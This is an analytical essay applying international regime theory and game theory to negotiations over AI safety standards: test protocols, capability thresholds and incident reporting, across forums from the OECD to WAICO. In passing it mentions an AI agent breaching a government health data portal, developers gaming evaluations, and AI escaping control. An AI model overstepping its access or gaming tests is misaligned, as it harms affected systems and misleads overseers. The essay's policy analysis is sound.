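# How standing international regimes shape negotiation over AI safety standards

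## What a standing regime is and which AI safety standards are being negotiated

An international regime is a set of rules and shared expectations that governments build up around a single subject, such as civil aviation, shipping, banking supervision or nuclear safety. The regime for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is at a much earlier stage. Governments and the companies that develop AI models are negotiating safety standards, which are shared specifications for how to test a system, which test results require action, and which failures must be reported. These talks take place in decades-old bodies, in bodies that governments founded for AI, and at one-off meetings.

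Two governments that want a rule for telling each other about AI incidents could negotiate it in a body they both already belong to, with a chair, a voting procedure and earlier texts. Or they could call a new meeting to negotiate it. Which approach would produce a rule sooner?

After a summit between the United States and China in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, as the Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White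 House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the official versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can carry a message, each government would have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Only then could the two governments agree on which incidents are serious enough for one to alert the other. An existing body could not have spared them the first step, but it might have shortened the second if its members had already agreed on what counts as an incident. A larger body would also have brought in other governments with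 their own objections, and Washington and Beijing may have got as far as they did because they negotiated alone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA also quoted, thought the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. If he is right, negotiating outside an existing body did not hold the two governments back.

### Regime, organisation, forum and treaty

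Scholars of international relations mostly start from the definition in Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), in which a regime consists of "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in a given area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions for action, and decision-making procedures are the accepted ways of making collective choices.

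In a regime for AI incidents, the principle might be that an AI failure in one country can do harm in another. The norm would be that a government which learns of such a failure ought to warn the others. A rule would set a deadline, say notice within 24 hours of discovery, and a procedure would determine how members could later change 24 hours to 72. Krasner treats a change of rules or procedures as a change within a regime, and a change of principles or norms as a change of the regime itself. Members of a working regime can argue about the deadline without reopening the question of whether to warn each other, while two governments without a regime have to settle both.

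The definition is based on expectations, so a regime includes more than its legal texts. In a survey of research on environmental regimes for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Levy, Young and Zürn counted informal principles and norms as part of a regime along with the formal ones. They also found that nearly all environmental regimes include at least one formal agreement among states.

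Aviation shows how a treaty, an organisation, a forum and a regime are related. The Chicago Convention of 1944 is a treaty, a legally binding written agreement between states. It created an organisation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), with its own staff, budget and legal standing. ICAO's Assembly is a forum, a place where governments negotiate, and it is standing because it meets repeatedly under settled procedures. The regime includes all of these and the expectations that make them work, such as the expectation that one state will recognise another's aircraft certificates if they meet the common minimum standards.

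A treaty, an organisation and a regime can develop separately. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. The first signatories included Russia, Brazil and Serbia as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By late November there were 38 signatories, as the Russian business site Клерк.ру reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). WAICO therefore has a treaty and the beginnings of an organisation, but it is doubtful that it has a regime, since its members have had almost no time to learn what to expect of one another when a model turns out to be dangerous. The US–China dialogue is a new forum without a treaty or an organisation behind it.

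Krasner's definition leaves open whether regimes have any effect. *Structural causes and regime consequences* distinguishes three positions. Conventional structural theorists, who explain what states do by power and interest, regard regimes as ineffectual at best. Theorists in the tradition of the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius see regimes as an inherent part of international life. Modified structural theorists hold that regimes matter only under certain restricted conditions. This third view is the most useful for AI, because evidence can show under which conditions regimes matter and for which kinds of rule.

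### Rules, precedents and the cost of breakdown

A standing regime differs from a one-time meeting in three ways that could plausibly affect how quickly governments agree and what they agree on.

A standing regime has rules, above all rules about how to make decisions. Delegates who want a duty to report AI incidents therefore don't first have to negotiate who may attend, who drafts, and how many objections block a text. But if the rules let any single member block a text, a government that dislikes incident reporting can oppose it more easily inside the regime than outside.

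A standing regime also has precedents, the texts and decisions its members have already accepted. If it has already defined "incident", it can reuse that definition, and a delegate who wants a different one has to explain why. This saves time if the old definition suits the new subject. But if members wrote it for software faults and now need a rule for AI agents (programs that take actions on a computer on their own) that break into other people's systems, following the precedent may quickly lead them to a poor rule.

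A standing regime can also increase what a party loses if the talks fail or it walks out. At a one-off meeting, the loss may be small, such as public embarrassment and the lack of an agreed text. A government that leaves a standing body may forfeit its vote on later standards, its access to other members' information, or goodwill it needs on another subject. This gives members a reason to keep talking, but it may also make a cautious government reluctant to join, or willing to join only if the duties are weak.

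Rules are part of Krasner's definition, and precedents are one way expectations converge. Losses from breakdown are a possible consequence of having a regime, not part of the definition, and in some regimes they are very small. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, used nearly the same definition as Krasner to explain why governments want regimes.

### Three kinds of safety standard

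"AI safety standard" covers three kinds of commitment that differ considerably in what they demand. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared AI policy today to writing traffic law when nobody has agreed on speed limits, crash tests or even what a car is. Crash tests illustrate the first kind, a method of measurement, and speed limits illustrate the second, a limit that carries a duty. The third kind is a reporting duty, like a driver's duty to report a collision.

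A **test-method standard** specifies which tasks to give a model, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets, and how to record the results. To follow it, a developer has to run the test as described and document it well enough for somebody else to repeat it. A government has to employ people who can check such work and, if the standard is to save anyone effort, accept results from another country's laboratory that used the same method.

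Drafting of this sort is under way in the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs an AI consortium. The consortium brought together more than 280 organisations in 2023, and NIST has since renamed it and reopened it to new members, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). One of its six task groups is to write "zero drafts", early versions of testing and evaluation standards, and hand them to the private sector's standard-setting process. Another is to produce templates for documenting models and their tests. None of this work requires a developer to act when a model shows an alarming level of skill at, for example, hacking.

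An **evaluation threshold** is a test result or measured capability that triggers a stated duty. Duties such as strengthening safeguards, restricting access or delaying a release can be expensive for a developer. A government has to decide which duty applies, who measures, and what happens when the developer disputes the result.

In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for "cyber-capable" AI systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They also wanted the most advanced models kept off external networks at first (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, Report, 2026, citing Reuters). A working standard would have to specify how well a model must perform, and on which test, to count as cyber-capable. Developers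 whose models are near that threshold would have a strong interest in where it is set.

An incident-reporting duty requires those bound by it to tell others about an AI failure, breach or near miss within a set time. A developer has to detect the event, keep logs that show what happened, and tell the authorities even when the news is embarrassing. A government has to receive the report, protect any secrets in it, and decide what to pass on to other governments.

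It is difficult to decide which events should require a notice, and the experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Triolo expected one likely trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Australia has said that an agent of the American developer OpenAI breached a government health data portal. If Australia and the United States applied Triolo's test, such a breach would require a notice, but under Chan's it might not unless it did serious damage.

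A forum can make progress on one kind of standard and none on another. Ahead of the next Trump–Xi meeting, planned for Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The exchange could lead to a common test method and the channel to a reporting duty, but neither standard would be an evaluation threshold.

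### The forums in late 2026

Eight forums had some part in AI safety standards by late 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the government institutes that test AI models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income economies. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish technical standards through national standards bodies. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 researchers and a Global Dialogue, which Partnership on AI describes as a meeting to discuss cooperation and best practices. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drafted an AI convention. The UK, the EU and the US have signed it, as Daily Sabah reported in *UK, EU, US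 ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The other three forums are the AI summits, the US–China dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Does its output bind? | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Agreement among the institutes | No | No legal penalty; loss of a part in joint testing |
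| OECD | Mostly high-income economies | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain | Decisions do; recommendations, including its AI Principles, do not | A year's notice and a seat in all other OECD work |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, no more than a quarter of all votes against | Only where a law or contract requires the standard | A vote on later drafts |
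| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 193 states; 40 researchers on the panel | The General Assembly sets the mandate; the Dialogue discusses | No | Nothing in law; an absent state keeps its UN seat |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council members and other states that join, and the EU | All parties must accept an amendment | Yes, for those that ratify | Three months' notice |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | No | Some bad publicity |
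| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | No binding duties announced | Nothing in law; possible damage to other talks |
| WAICO | 38 signatories by November 2026 | Untested; ratification still under way | The founding agreement does, for states that ratify | A signatory that has not ratified can simply stay out |

The United States and China both take part in the UN, ISO/IEC, the summits and their own dialogue, none of which imposes binding duties on AI by itself. The two treaties in the table divide them. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention and stayed out of WAICO, while China was the first to ratify the WAICO agreement, as Brasil de Fato reported in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). A forum's power to bind does less for AI safety if either country is missing from it. An ISO/IEC standard can have considerable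 practical force without a treaty once enough buyers and regulators insist on it.

As the last column shows, a government loses little by leaving almost any of these forums. The OECD is the main exception, because a member that quits over AI also gives up its seat in talks on tax, trade and much else. Even there, the potential loss does little to restrain members, since a government can ignore a recommendation without leaving. Any loss from leaving the US–China dialogue would come from outside the AI talks. InfoCom noted that the September summit also produced agreed recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a walkout from the AI talks could put these at risk if either government linked the two.

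## Why agreeing on a standard is hard: choosing a rule, keeping it and dividing the gains

A government can leave most AI forums with few consequences, but it will leave, or quietly break a rule, only if it has something to gain. Members gain almost nothing by departing from some standards, while other standards give every member a reason to cheat from the first day. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which standards give members a reason to cheat.

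### Choosing a test protocol

Suppose two countries each have a government institute that tests AI models for hacking skill. Country 1's institute has built its tools around protocol A, and Country 2's around protocol B. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to Country 1 and the second is its value to Country 2. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Country 2 uses A | Country 2 uses B |
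|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 uses A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

If both use A, each institute can rely on the other's results, and a developer that sells in both countries has to run the tests only once. Country 1 gets the full benefit, worth 4. Country 2 gets the same benefit minus the cost of retraining its staff and rebuilding its tools, which leaves 2. If both use B, Country 1 bears those costs instead. If the protocols don't match, neither institute can use the other's results, developers test everything twice, and both countries get 0.

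Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Once both have settled on A, Country 2 would drop from 2 to 0 by going back to B. The difficulty comes before they settle, when each holds out for its own protocol. If they can't talk and each chooses at random, neither can gain by changing its odds when both pick their own protocol two times in three. They then match only four times in nine and average 4/3 each, which is less than the 2 a country gets by accepting the other's protocol.

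Stein, who first made the argument in a 1982 article, calls this a dilemma of common aversions in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), because the parties agree on what to avoid even if they disagree on what to do instead. The remedy is coordination. In one of his examples, from aviation, a pilot and an air traffic controller may speak any language they share, but every control centre must have enough English speakers on duty for pilots who don't know the local language. This rule needs little policing, since a pilot who can't talk to the tower is the first to suffer.

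A coordination rule can favour particular parties or circumstances. Stein imagines two cars arriving at a crossing together. If Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens, the Volkswagen driver always waits. A rule that favours the car on the right lets each driver go first about half the time. The equivalent of the Cadillac rule for AI tests would be to adopt the protocol of the country with the biggest AI industry. A more even rule would use protocol A for hacking tests and protocol B for biology tests. If the two subjects matter equally, each country averages 3.

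Above all, each party has to know such a rule and know that the others know it. Stein thinks a convention is enough, without an institution. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) write in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of regime theory, that if there is an organisation, its job is to collect and pass on information about what members intend to do. A country gains nothing by secretly using a different protocol, so if it drops the common one, it does so openly, to push the others towards the one it prefers.

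### Keeping a costly promise

Now suppose the two countries have agreed that developers must add expensive safeguards to any model that scores above a certain level on the hacking test, and hold back its release until the safeguards work. Each government can enforce the rule or let its developers break it.

| | Country 2 complies | Country 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
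| **Country 1 cuts corners** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries comply, each pays for safeguards but faces less danger from models that criminals could use against banks or hospitals, and each gets 3. If both cut corners, their developers keep pace with each other, but dangerous models circulate in both countries, and each gets 1. If only one cuts corners, it gets 5, because its developers release first and win customers while the other country's restraint still removes part of the danger. The country that complied gets 0, because it has paid for safeguards, lost customers and is still threatened by the other country's models.

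Country 1 does better by cutting corners whatever Country 2 does: it gets 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 complies, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Country 2 is in the same position, so both cut corners and get 1, although both would get 3 if they complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, an enforcement problem. Stein calls it a dilemma of common interests and calls the remedy collaboration. Announcing the rule doesn't help, because each side already knows the rule and has a reason to break it.

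Collaboration requires much more of a regime's members, who have to define cheating and set up procedures that can detect it. Stein's examples include US-Soviet arms control agreements and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up a market and had an elaborate structure for monitoring compliance.

The table gives a rough idea of how much monitoring and punishment an agreement needs. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a member that cheats, and a member that is caught loses *F*. Cheating on a compliant partner is then worth 5 − *dF* on average, so complying is better only if *dF* is greater than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be above 4, which is more than the agreement is worth to either member. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty of about 2.2 is enough. Part of the penalty can come from repeated dealings, since a member that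 cheats also risks losing the other's future cooperation.

Some writers on AI deny that safeguards have this structure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect only if the other defects. A state that wins the race might lose control of the system, provoke a war or upset its own politics, so winning is less attractive than it looks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly ranks joint restraint as the best outcome for a state, followed by racing alone, both sides racing and, worst, restraint alone.

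In the safeguards table, this means lowering the lone corner-cutter's payoff from 5 to 2. Mutual compliance is then stable, since neither country would swap 3 for 2, but mutual corner-cutting is stable too. A country that thinks the other will comply with probability *p* expects 3*p* from complying and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cutting corners, so it should comply if *p* is above one half. A regime could help by giving each side reason to expect the other to comply. Hasenclever and colleagues cite the superpowers' arrangements for preventing accidental war as a regime of this kind, but Stein doubts that a regime is needed once each side knows what the other wants.

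The trust dilemma is a plausible model for a system that might escape everyone's control, but less so for a hacking threshold, where a developer can make money from an early release while most of the damage falls on strangers. The prisoner's dilemma seems the safer assumption for most of the thresholds that governments are likely to discuss soon.

### Who gets the better deal

Both matching outcomes in the protocol table are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one country better off without making the other worse off. Economists call the set of efficient outcomes the Pareto frontier. Krasner argued in 1991, from the history of global communications, that the main problem there was disagreement among states about which point on the frontier to choose, rather than states getting stuck in outcomes that were bad for everyone. He argued that national power settled these disagreements.

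In his cases of radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was lopsided, states did not agree on basic principles, and no regime formed. In telecommunications and radio spectrum allocation, no state could settle the division on its own. Governments created regimes for these, but the principles and rules changed as power shifted. On this account, states that can get what they want alone have little use for a regime, and a regime that does form still reflects which states depend on which others.

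The radio spectrum also shows how a coordination rule can stop working. Stein describes a system in which international meetings set aside bands for particular uses, and each country then claimed a free frequency by registering and using it. This worked well while there were enough frequencies to go around. *Economics of spectrum allocation* describes how developing countries later pressed for changes to sharing rules that a small group of high-technology nations had established. By then, Stein notes, some countries preferred interference to having no frequency at all. Because interference was no longer the worst outcome for them, the coordination problem began to require enforcement.

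The same could happen with AI testing. A country that gets its protocol into wide use before talks begin can take the payoff of 4 and leave the others to adapt. The early drafts of testing standards that NIST's consortium is to write could have this effect if developers abroad adopt them. A country can also use its influence inside a standards body. If Country 2 has to adapt, it gets only 2, but if Country 1 pays 1 towards Country 2's retraining, both end up with 3. Common test methods may therefore depend as much on who pays for the change as on which method is technically better.

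### Where the three kinds of AI standard fall

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses game theory to examine AI safety risks, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt (also called the trust dilemma), and standard-setting as a coordination problem. But AI safety standards differ too much in what they require of developers to all be treated as coordination problems.

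**Test methods** come closest to a coordination problem, because an institute that departs from the common method mostly makes its own results less useful to others. This holds only if other people can repeat the test. A developer could train its model on the test questions or report only the best of several runs, and such cheating works because it is secret. The temptation to cheat grows once a result triggers a duty, because every developer then prefers the method that makes its own model look harmless.

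**Evaluation thresholds** raise both problems. Suppose that the best models in Country 1 score 70 on a hacking test and those in Country 2 score 55. A threshold of 60 binds only Country 1, and a threshold of 50 binds both, so the two governments have a distributional dispute before either has to comply. After they settle it, each is still tempted not to comply, as in the safeguards table. Thresholds fit the account in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998), which treats bargaining and enforcement as successive phases of the same problem.

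For **incident reporting**, choosing a form and a deadline is easy, but getting both sides to report is hard because silence is tempting and difficult to detect. An honest report may also reveal how capable a model is, how its developer protects it, or a weakness that an adversary could exploit. The safeguards table leaves out this loss. Call it *e* and treat "comply" as "report". If both report, each gets 3 − *e*. With *e* at 1, each is still better off if both report than if both stay silent, but the expected penalty needed to deter silence rises from 2 to 3. With *e* above 2, each is worse off if both report than if both stay silent, so they no longer share an interest in enforcing reporting. A confidential channel or a narrower report, which lowers *e*, might then do more good than a heavier penalty.

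A country without leading developers would like to receive incident reports but has few to send in return. Hasenclever and colleagues call such a one-sided situation a suasion game, in which the party satisfied with things as they are will cooperate only if the other can offer or threaten something on another subject.

The political scientist Michael Zürn thought regimes were most likely to form in trust dilemmas, then in coordination problems, then in prisoner's dilemmas, and least likely in suasion games. If he is right, countries should agree on common test methods before thresholds, and on reporting duties between unequal countries last. The evidence for his ranking is encouraging but limited. A team based in Tübingen studied thirteen subjects, most of them in East–West relations before 1989, and found that the type of problem mattered a good deal. But a regime eventually formed in all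 thirteen, so these cases alone can't show which problems prevent one.

### When rivals compare their gains

The discussion so far has assumed that each country cares only about its own gains. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states care at least as much about the gap between their gains and their partners'. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he wrote that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if it would gain a great deal itself.

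If each country wants only to maximise its lead, both agreements fail. Joint compliance with safeguards is then worth 0 to each country, and so is joint corner-cutting. Stein concludes that such competitors have no common interest on which to build a regime. They can't agree on a protocol either. Country 2 trails by 2 under protocol A but is level under a mismatch, so it prefers the mismatch. Country 1 likewise prefers a mismatch to protocol B, so each keeps its own protocol.

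Real governments presumably fall somewhere in between. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", *ψ*. If *ψ* is 0, the state ignores its rival, and if *ψ* is 1, it cares only about the gap. The same formula, applied to the payoffs above, shows how much rivalry each agreement can survive:

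- Protocol A for everything is worth 2 − 4*ψ* to Country 2. This beats a mismatch only if *ψ* is below 1/2.
- The even split of protocols is worth 3 − 3*ψ* to each country, which beats a mismatch at any *ψ* below 1.
- Joint compliance with safeguards remains better than joint corner-cutting at any *ψ* below 1, but the gain from cheating on a compliant partner rises from 2 to 2 + 3*ψ*. At a *ψ* of 1/2 the expected penalty has to exceed 3.5.
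- The trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma once *ψ* passes 1/3.

The last result is a problem for the optimistic view of a superintelligence race. Even if both governments believe that winning is dangerous, fairly modest rivalry can bring the temptation back, unless they think the danger is much greater than assumed here.

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that concern about relative gains generally weakens as the number of states grows. If Country 2 compares itself with the average of ten rivals, only one of which is its partner in the deal, the partner's payoff of 4 adds just 0.4 to that average. Protocol A is then worth 2 − 0.4*ψ* to Country 2, which is positive however intense the rivalry. Refusing also achieves less when there are many states, because the others can cooperate and gain without the one that refused. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number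 of States in the International System Increases*, objects that this line of analysis depends on two implicit assumptions that he considers inaccurate.

Snidal's reply, even if right in general, applies less well when two states lead. He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two parties, and on advanced AI the United States and China measure themselves mainly against each other. Adding thirty governments to the negotiations does little to change that. It can still help with test methods, since neither leader can deny the other the benefits of a method that thirty other countries already use. It helps much less with thresholds, because restraint by thirty countries without leading developers can't substitute for restraint by a country that has them.

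Rivals sometimes agree when the agreement does not change the gap between them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives an example from November 2024, when the United States and China agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Hasenclever and colleagues similarly distinguish goods that states value for their own sake, such as butter, from goods they value by comparison with what others have, such as guns. Data on East–West conflicts supported the expectation that states agree more easily about the first kind. A common way of recording test results belongs mostly to the first kind. A threshold that delays only one country's leading model is much closer to the second, and Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept a threshold unless it slows both of them by about the same amount.

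## How a permanent forum lowers the cost of reaching agreement

Two governments can fail to make a deal even when both would gain from it. Somebody has to find terms that suit both sides, check each side's claims and work out who pays, which takes time and skilled staff. The political scientist Robert Keohane based his theory of regimes on these obstacles. He thought regimes resembled contracts more than governments, because they seldom force a state to do anything but make its next agreement easier to reach.

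### Why bargains fail without an institution

Keohane's 1982 article centres on why governments take the trouble to negotiate a regime when they could settle each problem as it comes up.

Keohane's answer inverts a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase showed that parties who harm each other can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. If these conditions held among states, they could make one-off deals at no cost and would not need regimes. But no world government enforces liability, information is expensive and often secret, and negotiations can tie up officials for years. A regime is useful if it makes up for at least one of these defects. Keohane did not expect regimes to do much about liability, since states can overturn a regime's rules, but he expected them to do more about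 bargaining costs and information.

Suppose a deal takes 10 units of effort when negotiators start from nothing, and 6 in a forum that already has a chair, staff and procedures. Setting up the forum takes another 20. Negotiating separately then takes less total effort for up to four deals, the same for five, and more for six or more. Keohane therefore expected governments to want regimes where "issue density" is high, meaning that many important subjects arise close together and a deal on one affects the others.

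Once the forum exists, its members have already spent the 20, so even a single extra deal costs 6 inside it against 10 outside. For this reason, *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and can last even when all their members would prefer somewhat different rules. An old body can therefore be a sensible place to negotiate AI standards even if nobody would found it for that purpose today. But a deal there may cost more than 10 if the body's staff know nothing about AI, or if its members include governments with no interest in the subject.

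Keohane considered information the most important thing a regime provides. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so refuse sales that would have benefited both sides. Governments have the same problem with test results. Suppose Country 1 would save 4 by relying on Country 2's test of a model if Country 2's institute worked carefully, but would lose 6 if the work was careless. Country 1 should accept the result only if it thinks careful work is more than 60% likely. If it puts the chance at 50%, it refuses the result even when the institute has worked carefully. Common reporting rules and regular contact between the two staffs might raise its estimate to 75%, and relying on the result would then be worth 1.5 on average.

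Secretive governments make poor partners because other states can't judge how firmly these governments support a deal, and so give their promises less weight. Keohane thought frank contact between working-level officials helped more than formal exchanges between closed bureaucracies. Such openness is difficult in AI testing, because the results other governments most need to see may also be the most dangerous to share.

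A regime can also link one subject to another. Keohane imagined a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want import quotas. The quotas would break the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade regime of the time, and could make it harder for the country to sell its semiconductors abroad, even though they may look attractive by themselves. Links also give negotiators more to trade, since a government that loses on one subject can gain on another. Such swaps are harder across regimes, because different ministries usually handle the subjects at home and the one that would lose has little reason to agree. A forum that deals only with AI testing can therefore offer little to a member that dislikes the proposed method.

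The theory applies only where governments already have some interest in common, and even then easier bargaining is not always better. With three or more parties, a member of any coalition may have a better offer elsewhere, and if negotiating takes no effort, the parties may renegotiate forever. A forum can also be busy without being useful. Keohane quoted the scholar Susan Strange's 1979 complaint that international officials were circulating more drafts than ever while governments increasingly acted alone.

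### A committee, a race or both

Keohane noted that when the parties only need to follow the same rule, it may not matter much which one they pick. But the choice matters a good deal in the dispute over test protocols A and B, because one country has to retrain its staff. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared a committee, a market race and a hybrid of the two as ways of settling such disputes over technical standards.

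In the committee, the parties talk before either makes an irreversible choice. In the race, each party can permanently adopt its own standard or wait, without talking to the other, and the race succeeds if one moves first and the other follows.

In the protocol table, a match is worth 4 to the country whose protocol wins and 2 to the other, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either. Suppose the committee and the race each have two rounds. In the committee, each country insists on its protocol or gives way, and unless exactly one gives way in the first round, they meet again. In the race, a country that sees the other adopt a protocol follows, since 2 is better than 0. If both adopt their own protocols at once, they are stuck with a mismatch. Neither country has any reason to expect the other to yield, so both choose at random, with odds such that neither could do better by changing its own.

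| | Match in round one | Match by the end of round two | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee** | 32% | 62% | 1.87 |
| **Race** | 49% | 57% | 1.71 |

The committee is slower than the race because each country knows another meeting will follow, so it has little to lose by holding out in the first round and insists on its own standard four times in five. But the countries can still resolve a clash at the next meeting, whereas a clash in the race is final. Even if a match in the second round is worth a tenth less than one in the first, the committee has the higher expected value, 1.82 against 1.67.

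These numbers are only illustrative, but Farrell and Saloner reached the same ranking. In their model, a committee was slower than the market but more likely to coordinate, and it performed better even after they allowed for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which the parties talk but either may also go ahead alone, did better still. A country that adopts its own protocol outright can end a stalemate because the other then gains by following.

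The result is encouraging for common test methods, but it doesn't solve the enforcement problem that thresholds raise. Delays can also be longer than in the two-round example. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) found that waiting for one side to give in could be excessively slow, and discussed starting early as one remedy. For AI institutes, that would mean agreeing on methods before each has built its own tools and trained its own staff.

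### Secretariats and expert networks

A secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation, can help governments reach agreement sooner. Keohane described secretariats as mediators and sources of unbiased information that all members receive more or less equally. This information matters most to small governments, which don't have the resources to check everything a large one tells them.

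Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* gives a less obvious reason for having a neutral party. In their model, each side privately knows how good its own proposal is, and the only benefit of delay is that it helps select the better one. Sometimes that is worth the wait, and sometimes choosing at random immediately would be better. A neutral party that can break deadlocks may do better than either waiting or choosing at random, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better. An AI secretariat might therefore be useful without being a leading testing laboratory, but its members would have to let it make some decisions, which governments are usually reluctant to allow.

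Experts can also help by changing what governments want. Keohane took each state's interest in an agreement as given. The political scientist Ernst Haas instead examined how knowledge helps to define political objectives and interests in *Why Collaborate?* (1980). His son Peter Haas later developed the idea of an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy goal. His best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where marine scientists and ecologists advised governments that were otherwise on poor terms. As those experts gained influence in national administrations, their governments came to support stronger controls.

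Experts can help governments reach agreement only if they agree among themselves and have access to the people who decide. AI researchers broadly agree on how to run a sound experiment, but they agree much less on how dangerous advanced models are or what governments should do about them. An epistemic community of these researchers is therefore more likely to produce a common test method than a common threshold. The institutes that governments have set up to test AI models give such experts a place inside government.

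### The network of AI institutes

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of AI safety institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were possible members, but in September Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken named Kenya as the last member for the time being.

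The network's ten members met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, chaired by the United States. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that, before the meeting, they had agreed on a mission statement and four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They had also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These terms were unlikely to draw objections. The members had not yet settled how the network would govern itself or how often it would meet, so it was only just becoming a standing forum.

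By then the members had already tested a model together, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes leading the exercise. They examined its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes things up when it is supposed to rely on material it has been given. The main lesson was that small differences in testing methods, and in the techniques used to get the best performance out of the model, could change the results. Two institutes could therefore test the same model in good faith and report different scores, a problem that a common protocol is meant to solve. The members intended the exercise as a pilot for broader tests before the Paris summit of February 2025.

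In December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, an AI research conference. They dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The first detailed list of what the members agreed on came out in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It has eight areas of consensus:

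- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should suit the model's settings to the purpose, which may be to find its best possible performance or its ordinary performance.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
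- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
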